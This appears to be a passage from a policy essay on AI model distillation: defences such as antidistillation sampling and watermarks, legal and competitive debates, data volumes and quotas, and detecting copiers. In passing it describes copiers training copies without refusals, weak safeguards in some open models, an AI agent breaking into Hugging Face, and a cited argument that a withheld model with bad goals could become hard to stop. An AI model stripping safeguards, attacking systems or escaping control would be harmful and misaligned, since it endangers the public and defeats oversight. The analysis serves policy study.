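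Calculating this directly would be far too slow, because the provider would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary each time the teacher wrote a word. But the order of the two gradients in the product doesn't matter, and this allows a shortcut. The provider calculates ∇ℓ once, makes a copy of the proxy whose parameters it has moved a small distance ε in that direction, and compares the two:

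Δ̂(token) = [log p(token; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(token; θ)] ÷ ε

The altered copy is slightly worse at mathematics. If it gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, learning that token tends to push a student in the same bad direction. Running both versions once scores the whole vocabulary. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp[log p(token; teacher) ÷ τ + λΔ̂(token)]

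The temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is, and λ controls how strongly the method interferes. With λ at zero, the teacher generates text normally.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "then" 40%. If λΔ̂ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then", the probabilities become about 36% and 64%. A reader would hardly notice the change in one sentence, but a student trained on thousands of traces would learn many such changes.

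Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter proxy from the Qwen family, and a 3-billion-parameter student from the Llama family. The method harmed the student even though the provider's calculations used a proxy from a different family. The teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, but its traces left the student less accurate than before distillation. When the researchers instead made the teacher's writing more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before its traces did as much harm.

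The 70% is itself a loss. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% at a setting where the teacher's fell by about 20%. Few companies would pay for a coding assistant that had become a fifth less accurate to protect its maker. A provider could use the method only on suspected copiers, much as the US agencies recommended, but then it would have to judge customers, and a verified company with ordinary-looking requests would get the unaltered text.

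Later work tries to reduce this drawback. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch languages midway through its reasoning on English questions. The final answer could still be correct, so testing accuracy alone would miss the damage. The paper also criticizes the need to run a proxy whenever the teacher generates text, and it aims for traces that stay fluent but are less useful as training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace, which keeps the rest coherent and makes the interference harder to detect.

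Copiers can recover at least some of the lost value by processing the outputs or training the student further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached its conclusion by testing antidistillation sampling on a student of only half a billion parameters, so its results may not carry over exactly to large models. The favourable results call for the same caution, because most evaluations assume a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. That assumption poorly describes laboratories that have spent months adapting to Anthropic's defences.

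Anthropic appears to have tried a different kind of interference. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, leaked source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, showed that the API silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions might have learned to rely on tools that do not exist.

### Marks that identify the source

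A provider can also leave the text useful for training but mark it, so that it can later recognise a student that learned from it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers see nothing unusual. Someone with the key can count how often the favoured half appears. In unmarked text of n tokens it should make up about half, so if it appears k times, the strength of the evidence is

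z = (k − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Suppose 560 tokens out of 1,000 come from the favoured half. Then z is about 3.8, and unmarked text would produce a result this high less than once in 10,000 tries. A student trained on enough marked text can pick up the same preference, which the provider can then detect by prompting the student and counting the favoured tokens in its answers. Unlike an audit of training data, this test needs no cooperation from the company that trained the student.

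If the provider used a different key for each customer, it could also identify the account the text came from. This would require stronger evidence, because each additional key adds another chance of a false match. If the provider tested keys for 10,000 customers at the level in the example, nearly one innocent customer would match by chance, on average. At the same 56% rate, 2,500 tokens would raise z to 6 and reduce the expected number of false matches to about one in 100,000. A real student would usually show a weaker preference, since its developer would have mixed the marked text with other data, perhaps from dozens of customers.

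Personal marks would make identity checks much more valuable, because a mark that leads to a verified company rather than a disposable email address gives the provider somebody to question or sue. The marks would also make a company that distills the model more likely to be caught, which identity checks alone hardly do.

The mark would still identify only the account. In the bank example, it would point to the bank, which did not know about the engineer's scheme. If the key was stolen, it would point to the victim. A customer might also have published some of Claude's text on its website, where an AI laboratory collected it along with everything else. The provider would have good reason to investigate but not enough evidence to punish anyone.

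Marks also work poorly where the model has little choice of words. A line of code often has only one sensible form, and favouring a different token could break the program. Coding is among the abilities copiers want most. None of the safeguards Anthropic listed in September marks the text of Claude's answers.

### What the customer has to receive

These methods have the same limit as a controlled environment, because customers must receive the finished answer or code in usable form. A company that uses Claude as an agent must also receive Claude's actions in readable form, because the company's own software carries them out.

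In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user reports that a login test fails after an hour and asks Claude to find and fix the cause. The reasoning stays hidden, but the customer can choose to see a short progress note in which Claude explains that the program never refreshes an expired token and says it is about to add the missing step. Claude then sends the customer's software an instruction to edit the file. Someone who saved the session would have the problem, a diagnosis and the repair, and could rerun the test to check the repair.

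A student model might learn a lot from such records even without the trace, depending on how many the copier collects. Anthropic could leave out the optional progress note, but it can't hide or distort the edit, because the customer is paying for a working login.

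## The case for accepting some copying, and the case for withholding the model

Every paying customer receives outputs that a student model can learn from. Some people conclude that providers and governments should accept some copying. Others would keep the strongest model inside the company that made it, or share it with very few. Both camps expect vetted customers to leak outputs, but they disagree about how much harm a copy does and how long the original stays ahead.

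### Letting customers learn from what they buy

Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which invests in and advises startups. Three days after the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, Tan said of distillation, "I would do nothing", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He also suggested an "American distillation regime", in which smaller US companies could train open-weight models on the outputs of leading American models.

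Tan wants these companies to come in "the front door", as ordinary customers, and does not defend the use of stolen credentials. Under this arrangement, a verified company that trained a rival model would be doing nothing wrong, so the provider would have no reason to investigate its intentions. Tan thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers do with the answers they receive, and he fears most that one company will get far ahead of the others. But he also wants the leading models to keep a price premium that sustains their developers' business, and he admits this balance is hard to strike.

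In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in Stratechery in July 2026, technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed a US law declaring the collection of training data to be fair use, and therefore permitted under copyright law. In exchange for this protection, the law would bar AI companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, at least for US companies.

The proposal responds to a common charge of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that when Anthropic accused the companies in February, commentators pointed out that it had itself agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for allegedly downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. A vetted customer that trains on Claude's answers has at least paid for them. The charge weakens Anthropic's claim to have been wronged, but it has no bearing on whether copies of its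 model are dangerous, for example because they could help somebody build a weapon.

Thompson also argues that the bans mainly hold back American developers, who obey them. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, pre-trained its model independently but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start supervised fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that this was legal, whereas the same use of GPT or Claude would have broken their terms. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Thinking Machines through a Chinese competitor.

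Sequoia, a venture capital firm, proposes much less than Tan does. It suggests that AI companies sell training rights to verified firms in the United States and allied countries. The firms would learn from models somewhat behind the best, the provider would meter and audit their use, and the most sensitive biological and hacking abilities could stay off limits. An identity check suits this arrangement better than it suits a ban, because a customer licensed to distil has no need to hide it. Contractors and thieves could still take outputs from a licensed firm, and if the firm published its model's parameters, companies refused a licence could download them. Both Sequoia and Y Combinator invest in the kind of startup that would benefit.

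Cheaper copies do not seem to have ruined the companies they imitate. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that enterprises were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models in late July, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3. Thompson explains that a copier's low price per token can overstate the savings. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, but Kimi reportedly used significantly more tokens per answer. If it needed twice as many, the saving on output would disappear.

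### Contract bans and competition

Courts may not enforce bans on using a model's output to build competing models. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that a provider probably owns no copyright in what its model writes, because copyright protects work by human authors. If so, the provider is using a contract to control the copying of text it does not own. Federal copyright law can override a contract that works like a private copyright, but American courts disagree about when it does. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing models are more vulnerable to this challenge than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, they knew of no AI company that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction.

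They would mostly welcome it if the bans failed, because the bans discourage honest research and restrict competition. They acknowledge that AI companies would lose one of their few tools against harmful misuse, and they want legislatures to decide which uses to prohibit.

The competition problem grows as AI companies start selling their own applications. A provider could then give its own products full access to a model while degrading or denying service to rivals, and US antitrust law is unlikely to stop it, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Purpose-based vetting could make this worse, because a startup that has to describe its plans to get access to Claude may be describing them to a future competitor.

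Computer fraud law offers providers little help against a vetted customer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that liability under the main federal statute depends on whether someone was allowed to access the information, not on why they wanted it. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) concludes that a copier who uses false accounts to get around a ban might break this law, but a customer who merely breaches the terms of service generally does not. Sokhansanj favors pursuing the fraud without giving AI companies new rights over outputs.

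Many companies made a similar distinction by signing Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that describes distillation as a widely used technique and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined later. The letter does not commit its signers to dropping contract bans. The bans would have some effect even if no court ever enforced them, because a provider can refuse to renew a customer's contract without winning a lawsuit.

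### How much copying contributes

Tolerating copying does less harm if the copying contributes little to the new model. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that it mainly gives the new model a start. A developer first trains the new model on another model's worked answers until it can solve some problems. Beren attributes the big improvements to the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the new model learns from its own attempts after a program checks them, and sees little use for the other model's text at that stage. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models.

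A developer that lost access to Claude could have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the correct answers. This takes more computing power, but DeepSeek showed with R1 that a model can learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The developer could also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do. Beren suspects that Chinese companies prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

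Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, reached a similar view of the February campaigns in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). That summer, he added in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. But he thinks copying does help a developer enter a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics.

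Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, describes distillation as a shortcut for independent companies that lack good data. It predicts that laboratories inside large technology companies will need distillation much less, since they can learn from their own users. Anthropic's September disclosures don't fit that prediction well, because Alibaba, one of those large companies, ran the biggest campaign, with 151 million exchanges. Alibaba might have managed without Claude, but it evidently thought the campaign was worth the effort.

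*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a position between the two sides. It estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can make a company's computing power go several times further, but probably not ten times. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power would still have the equivalent of less than a third of it if copying made that power go three times as far.

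Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that copying does not let China catch up completely. In a July post for Anthropic, he wrote that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones and partly make up for the chips that export controls keep from China. He and Beren therefore disagree less than it seems, and much of their disagreement is about how much a few months matter.

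### What a copy can do

Amodei values them highly because he fears that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the copied model is public. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Open weights matter more for these risks, since a developer can neither monitor who uses the model nor withdraw it after release.

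A copy can also lose the original's safeguards. Some of these are classifiers and monitoring that run on the provider's servers, which training on the model's outputs can't reproduce. The model's refusals of dangerous requests do appear in its outputs, but the copier can leave them all out of the training data. The copy then learns to answer requests but not when to refuse them, unless its developer adds that training separately.

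Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests that found them far easier than American models to jailbreak, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. But distillation may not be the cause, since a developer can also neglect safeguards in a model it built without distillation. Sokhansanj wants a US government institute to study whether distillation strips away safeguards, whether it adds dangerous abilities, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. Another copy adds little danger if existing models already offer that help.

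Copies can also be useful to defenders. In July an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's security staff turned to American models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers and blocked their work. The staff instead analysed more than 17,000 log entries with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the companies the US agencies accuse of distillation. Thompson says the case proves that defenders need unrestricted models. It is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders, but attackers can download GLM 5.2 too. Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon and a defence could take years.

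### Keeping the strongest model inside the company

If a company withholds a model from all customers, nobody outside the company has an access key to steal or a transcript to sell, and the company doesn't have to guess why someone wants access. Epoch AI lists withholding a model among the limits on distillation, since another company with less computing power can't copy a model it can't reach.

There is also a commercial argument for withholding the model. According to Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a company with a long lead does best by selling its model at a high price. With a narrow lead, it may earn more by keeping the model and building products that competitors can't match. The article concedes that this would probably wipe out the company's API revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea and called concentrated power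 over AI "a terrifying thing". Lambert expects no leading company to give up its API soon.

Selling only finished products would not stop distillation either, because a coding assistant still has to output code, which customers could use to train another model. Products that output as little as Anthropic's code scanner provide less training data, but few customers could use them in place of a general model.

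Withholding a model also keeps it from people who might find its faults. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* observes that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of an internal model. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) objected that one company has too few staff to find every flaw in the software that hospitals and power grids depend on. It added that the security firm Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If so, the restriction hindered attackers less than it seemed to, though reproducing a known result is easier than finding it.

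The most serious objection to withholding a model concerns power. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. After several generations, the company may have a model far more capable than anything the public or the government has seen. Whoever controls that model, or the model itself if its goals are bad, could become very hard to stop. The post therefore opposes delaying a release unless the company also slows its development and internal use. It argues that releasing the model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a related complaint about the restricted releases of 2026.

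AI Futures Notes recommends public release, even though it lets competitors use the model for research and distill it by training on its outputs, which speeds up AI development and shortens the leader's advantage. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

A company that withholds its model from customers still has employees and contractors who could help others copy it. A contractor reportedly helped the forum group reach Mythos Preview, and an employee could save transcripts as the engineer at the bank did. Researchers also change jobs and take what they know with them. A company can watch a few thousand insiders far more closely than millions of customers, but some insiders have access to the model's parameters. Anyone who stole those would have the model itself and would not need to distil it.

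### How long a lead lasts

Withholding a model delays a copier only until rivals can match it without its outputs. Suppose a rival would need a months to do that, or c months once it could buy outputs, where c is shorter. If the provider keeps the model inside for d months, its lead is roughly

lead = the smaller of a and d + c

If a is nine months and c is four, immediate release gives the provider a four-month lead. Holding the model back for three months extends the lead to seven months, and holding it back for five extends it to nine. Any further delay gives no more protection against distillation, while customers, testers and defenders still don't have the model. If an approved partner leaks outputs from the first day, d is effectively zero for whoever receives them.

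Evidence from 2026 suggests that leads are short. In a technical report that Uren quotes, DeepSeek estimated in April that its open-weight V4 model was about three to six months behind the best models. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by a roughly constant interval. In July, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Palladium, an American magazine, judged it about as powerful as a model that the US government had restricted. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look closer than they are, so the real gap may be somewhat wider.

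These gaps don't show how long rivals would take without copying, because several of the companies had been training on the outputs of American models all along. If they depended on those outputs, withholding the model could gain more time than the gaps suggest.

Kimi K3 is the most important disputed case. A White House official accused Moonshot of building it with Claude Fable 5's outputs, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Withholding Fable 5 for longer might have slowed Moonshot down if the official is right. But if Lambert is right, Moonshot got close to the frontier without it, and a longer delay would have kept a good model from Anthropic's honest customers for very little protection.

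The value of a delay also depends on how people use the time. Software maintainers who spend three months repairing their systems with a model like Mythos Preview could prevent serious damage. If the model is only better at drafting contracts, a three-month delay would protect little besides Anthropic's sales.

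## How many outputs a copy needs, and whether an enterprise quota covers them

The risk from vetted customers depends on how much text a copier needs. One employee could collect 1,000 exchanges in a few days without anyone noticing, but 100 million would be more than almost any company uses. Researchers have trained useful student models on as few as about 1,000 examples and on more than a million. The number needed depends mostly on what the student can already do and how many different things the copier wants it to learn.

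### A thousand examples for a strong student

The best-known result with a small dataset comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and answer for each. It then selected 1,000, mainly by dropping questions the student model could already solve and favouring long traces from many subjects.

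The student was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Before training, it solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, it solved 15. It solved 17 when the researchers made it think for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, while Gemini solved 18.

Training on all 59,000 examples took more than 50 times as much computing and produced a student that solved 16 of the 30 problems. But 30 problems are too few to show that the other 58,000 examples were worthless, and within the researchers' own margin of error, the larger set could be up to 20 percentage points better. Choosing the examples carefully seemed to matter, because a student trained on 1,000 random ones solved only 11. LIMO, another 2025 project, also used a carefully selected set, of about 800 examples.

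A copier would have to request more outputs than they keep. Muennighoff and colleagues queried Gemini 59,000 times to settle on 1,000 examples, partly because they used the length of Gemini's traces to judge how hard each question was. A copier who already knew which questions were useful could send far fewer requests.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that so few examples were enough because the student had learned to reason during its original training on trillions of tokens, and the new examples only activated that ability. On this view, the student can already do the algebra, and training on the traces gets it to work longer, check its results and try another method when one fails.

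Results from students of different sizes fit this explanation. The table gives scores on the same AIME problems.

| Training set | Teacher | Student's parameters | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 32 billion | 1,000 | 27% | 50% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 17,000 | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSeek's own | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 800,000 | no figure | 73% |
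| Bespoke-Stratos | DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 17,000 | 15% | 14% |
| OpenThoughts, first release | DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 114,000 | 15% | 29% |
| OpenThoughts, third release | QwQ-32B | 7 billion | 1.2 million | 15% | 69% |

The same 17,000 examples more than doubled the larger student's score but did not raise the smaller one's. The smaller student improved on graduate-level science questions, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the developers reported gains for both sizes on their own tests. The sets differ in quality and teacher as well as size, so the table can't show exactly how much each additional example helps. But the smaller student evidently needed far more data to become good at competition mathematics. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses start with strong models, so the smaller numbers of examples are more relevant to them.

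### Why broad ability takes more

The 1.2 million examples come from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes good training data for reasoning. About 850,000 are in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Training on them raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average score on 12 tests from 24% to 55%, 12 points above DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size.

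Two findings in OpenThoughts would make a copier's work easier. Asking the teacher the same question repeatedly can enlarge a dataset at least 16-fold, so 75,000 questions could yield 1.2 million examples. OpenThoughts also tested many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none helped significantly. Similarly, Muennighoff and colleagues trained successfully on 1,000 examples even though their grader judged only 54% of the answers correct. A copier therefore has less reason to want an honest company's transcripts because employees have already checked the work. Transcripts of agents would still be useful, because without them the copier has to supply realistic tasks itself.

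A model can learn to check its work from a thousand mathematics problems, but not how a particular database handles time zones. Broader ability requires examples from many subjects. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) tested student models on questions that require both knowledge and reasoning, and their scores kept rising as the training set grew from 1,000 to 500,000 examples, even with randomly chosen examples.

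Developers' practice points to a similar scale. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert put typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts. Earlier, in Interconnects, he had dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from February as "only scratching the surface". He took Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns more seriously. He estimated that the two companies had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable.

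Anthropic has also experimented with distilling its models, and found that distillation can significantly improve a student's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its September report collected. This supports the view that a copier doesn't need a campaign of that size, but Anthropic did not publish the number it used, and the campaigns ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million. A large customer could easily collect enough if Anthropic needed fewer than 400,000. If Anthropic only needed fewer than 151 million, the finding doesn't show whether one customer could collect enough.

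### What agents need

Copiers now mostly want to train agents. Each training example for an agent is a trajectory, which is the record of a whole task. It includes every command the teacher model gave and what the computer returned. A trajectory usually takes several requests to produce, so there are more requests than trajectories.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teacher models on command-line tasks adapted from the programming site Stack Overflow. The researchers, most of whom work at Huawei, kept 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher. They trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen students on these trajectories and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate command-line benchmark.

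Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the four models, scoring 69% on the test, but it was the worst teacher, as its student scored 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39% and its student 20.6%. Claude finished tasks in about four turns on average, while DeepSeek took about seven because it inspected files before and after changing them. When the researchers prevented DeepSeek's student from learning from those inspections, the student's score fell to 13.8%. Guha and colleagues also found that a stronger model can be a worse teacher.

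However, Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved. This made the comparison fair but left out the tasks that only Claude could do, which are the best reason for a copier to choose Claude.

The researchers used 15,300 trajectories to raise a student model's score to 24.3%, about seven times its starting score but still far below Claude's. At seven exchanges each, the trajectories total about 107,000 exchanges, not counting failed attempts.

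Larger sets have produced more capable software agents. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes more than 200,000 trajectories in nine programming languages, produced by a MiniMax model and a Qwen model. Agents trained on them solved 62% of SWE-bench Verified and 37% of the harder SWE-bench Pro. At seven exchanges per trajectory, a set of this size would take about 1.4 million exchanges. But both teachers are open-weight models, so a copier could use them without an account from any provider.

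Collecting more outputs is not always the best use of a copier's money. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), four times as many attempts by the teacher did not match a smaller number of carefully constructed trajectories. *SWE-Trail* (2026) trained a student with 124 billion parameters on only 1,500 trajectories, five for each of 300 software problems. Using 13% more tokens to collect them raised the student's scores by less than a quarter of a point.

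A fixed collection also has gaps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that recorded trajectories cover only the situations the teacher encountered. If the student makes a mistake that Claude would not have made, it has no example of how to recover. A copier could fix this by letting the student work, then asking Claude what to do at the point where the student went wrong. That requires long-term access, so a modest account that stays open for a year may be more useful than one large collection.

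### Training without reasoning traces

The mathematics results from 2025 all depended on full reasoning traces, which any user of Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B could see. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI now gets a summary at most, so the copier can't assume that 1,000 answers from Claude would work as well as 1,000 traces from Gemini did. Lambert thinks data without reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on.

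Anthropic's own comparison was less discouraging for copiers, since the student trained on summaries still solved most of the software problems in the test. The command-line experiment also suggests that agents can learn from text a customer receives. At each turn, the teacher wrote a short analysis, a plan and the commands to run, and the student learned from these and from the computer's output. Training on Claude's trajectories raised the student's score from about 3.5% to 15.5%.

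None of these student models learned from unexplained answers, such as a number or a finished program. Such answers give a student little to imitate. An agent's commands, however, always reach the customer, so a student can imitate them even when the reasoning is hidden. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably raises the number of examples a copier needs much more in mathematics than in agentic coding.

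### What each account supplied

Most of the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's September report were not heavily used. Zhipu used 273 accounts over ten days and put 770,609 exchanges through a process for cleaning up Claude's reasoning, or about 280 exchanges per account per day. The rate may have been higher, because Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period. If all of those exchanges went through the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day.

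Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 20,000 requests a day, or 13 for each of its 1,500 accounts. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day.

These rates partly reflect the copiers' efforts to avoid attention, so they don't show how much one large account could provide. An honest company can easily exceed these rates. If each developer's coding agent sends 200 requests a day, a company with 100 developers sends as many as Xiaomi's whole campaign did.

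### What the published quotas allow

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the standard quotas for its API. The table shows the limits for Claude Opus 5.5 and how many exchanges each monthly spending cap would buy, assuming 5,000 output tokens per exchange and ignoring the cost of input.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Output tokens per minute | Exchanges the cap would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 400,000 | 5,000 |
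| Build | $1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 2 million | 2 million |
| Custom | None | Negotiated | No fixed number |

Even the lowest of these tiers would cover a set of 1,000 examples, which would cost about $100. A Scale customer could make 400 such exchanges a minute. At that rate, it would match Xiaomi's campaign in 17 hours and reach the monthly cap in three and a half days. In one month, it could collect more examples than OpenThoughts used. Large enterprises on the Custom tier negotiate their own limits and have no spending cap.

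A campaign of Alibaba's size would not fit within one account's quota. Three months at the Scale cap would allow about 6 million exchanges, and Alibaba made 151 million. It would have needed about 25 such accounts, far fewer than the thousands it used. A laboratory might find it harder to recruit 25 cooperative companies than to create thousands of fake identities, but an identity check would not necessarily expose those companies.

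New organisations may start with lower limits, which rise automatically as they use the API. The limits apply to the whole organisation, so a contractor with access to one workspace can use all the quota that everybody else leaves free, unless an administrator sets a lower limit for that workspace.

Anthropic designed these quotas to prevent abuse without interfering with common patterns of use. They depend little on what a customer says it needs, and a quota sized to declared work would be much tighter for most companies.

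### What a million exchanges cost

The cost of the teacher's output is the number of exchanges multiplied by the tokens in each and the price per token. Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. A million exchanges of 5,000 tokens therefore cost

1,000,000 × 5,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $125,000

The newer Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million, which reduces the total to $100,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $40 per million, or $200,000 for the set. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, and a copier with a list of mathematics problems can usually wait, so the set could cost $50,000 with Opus 5.5. An agent's trajectory is harder to collect this way because each request depends on the result of the last one.

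The cost depends more on the length of the exchanges than on the choice of model. A million exchanges with Opus 5 would cost $25,000 at 1,000 tokens each, and $625,000 at 25,000 tokens each, the top of Lambert's range. The copier also pays for hidden reasoning, so if Anthropic hides four-fifths of the output, a copier who pays for 5,000 tokens gets only 1,000.

Input can add a lot to the cost of agents, which resend the earlier conversation with each request. If every request contains 30,000 tokens, a million requests to Opus 5.5 would add $120,000 at the normal input price. But Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently stored. If each request repeats 27,000 of its 30,000 tokens from the previous one, the input costs about $20,000.

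All of these sums are small for a company that develops large AI models but large for an employee acting alone, unless the employer pays.

### When the extra use would stand out

In the earlier example, a bank made 20,000 exchanges a week and had room in its quota for another 10,000, while a contractor's engineer working for the bank secretly collected 2,000 a week. The table shows how long it would take to collect sets of the sizes used in the experiments.

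| Set to collect | Requests | The engineer, at 2,000 a week | All the spare quota, at 10,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1's final examples | 1,000 | Half a week | Less than a day |
| Claude's command-line trajectories | About 31,000 | 15 weeks | 3 weeks |
| s1's full pool | 59,000 | 30 weeks | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek's own set | 800,000 | Almost 8 years | A year and a half |
| OpenThoughts, third release | 1.2 million | Over 11 years | More than 2 years |

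The engineer could collect enough exchanges to improve one skill in a strong student model before the contract ended. This might not be noticeable from volume alone, since it would add only 10% to the bank's traffic. At that rate, a broad set of a million exchanges would take far too long. Collecting it within three months would require about 77,000 exchanges a week, almost four times the bank's honest use and well over its quota.

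Some companies use so much AI that a million extra exchanges would be hard to notice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A hundred people working like that would use $240,000 a day, so they would spend the $125,000 that a million exchanges cost in about half a day. If one of them collected a million exchanges over 60 working days to copy the model, the group's total spending would rise by less than 1%.

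OpenAI's researchers are a poor guide to how much ordinary customers use AI, because they work at a company that makes the models and have good reason to use them heavily. If 100 employees at another company each used $20 of AI a day, the same collection over the same 60 days would double the company's bill, and its finance department would probably question the increase before Anthropic did.

The gap between the two kinds of company may narrow. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds this growth among OpenAI's researchers. If an ordinary customer's use doubled every month for three months, a training set equal to half of its monthly traffic at the start would equal about 6% of its monthly traffic at the end. Growth that fast can't last long, but there is no reason to expect the number of examples a student model needs to rise with it.

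A copier can also spread its requests across many customers. If 50 engineers at 50 companies each sent 2,000 requests a week, they would collect a million outputs in ten weeks. At 5,000 output tokens per request and Opus 5's price, each employer would pay an extra $250 a week. Every company could be who it claimed to be, and only the data vendor who bought the transcripts would see the whole set.

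## Whether a provider can tell purpose from a customer's queries

Fifty engineers at fifty companies could collect a million outputs without any of them sending enough requests to stand out. A provider would have to examine the content and timing of the requests to catch them. Such monitoring detects crude copying fairly well, but it often flags honest work as copying. It also fails when a customer keeps the records of its ordinary business and later trains a model on them, because the requests show no sign of copying.

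### What monitoring looks for

In February Anthropic published a prompt similar to those copiers had sent in bulk. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". Any company might send such a prompt. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

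Each of the main warning signs can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Why copiers produce it | Why honest customers produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structure | A program puts thousands of problems into one template | A bank uses one template for every complaint letter |
| Volume concentrated on a few skills | The student model is weak at those skills | A software company uses Claude only for code |
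| Requests for reasoning | Reasoning teaches a student more than answers do | A tutoring company has to explain every step |
| Coordination between accounts | Spreading requests avoids quotas and bans | A company divides one large job among several keys |

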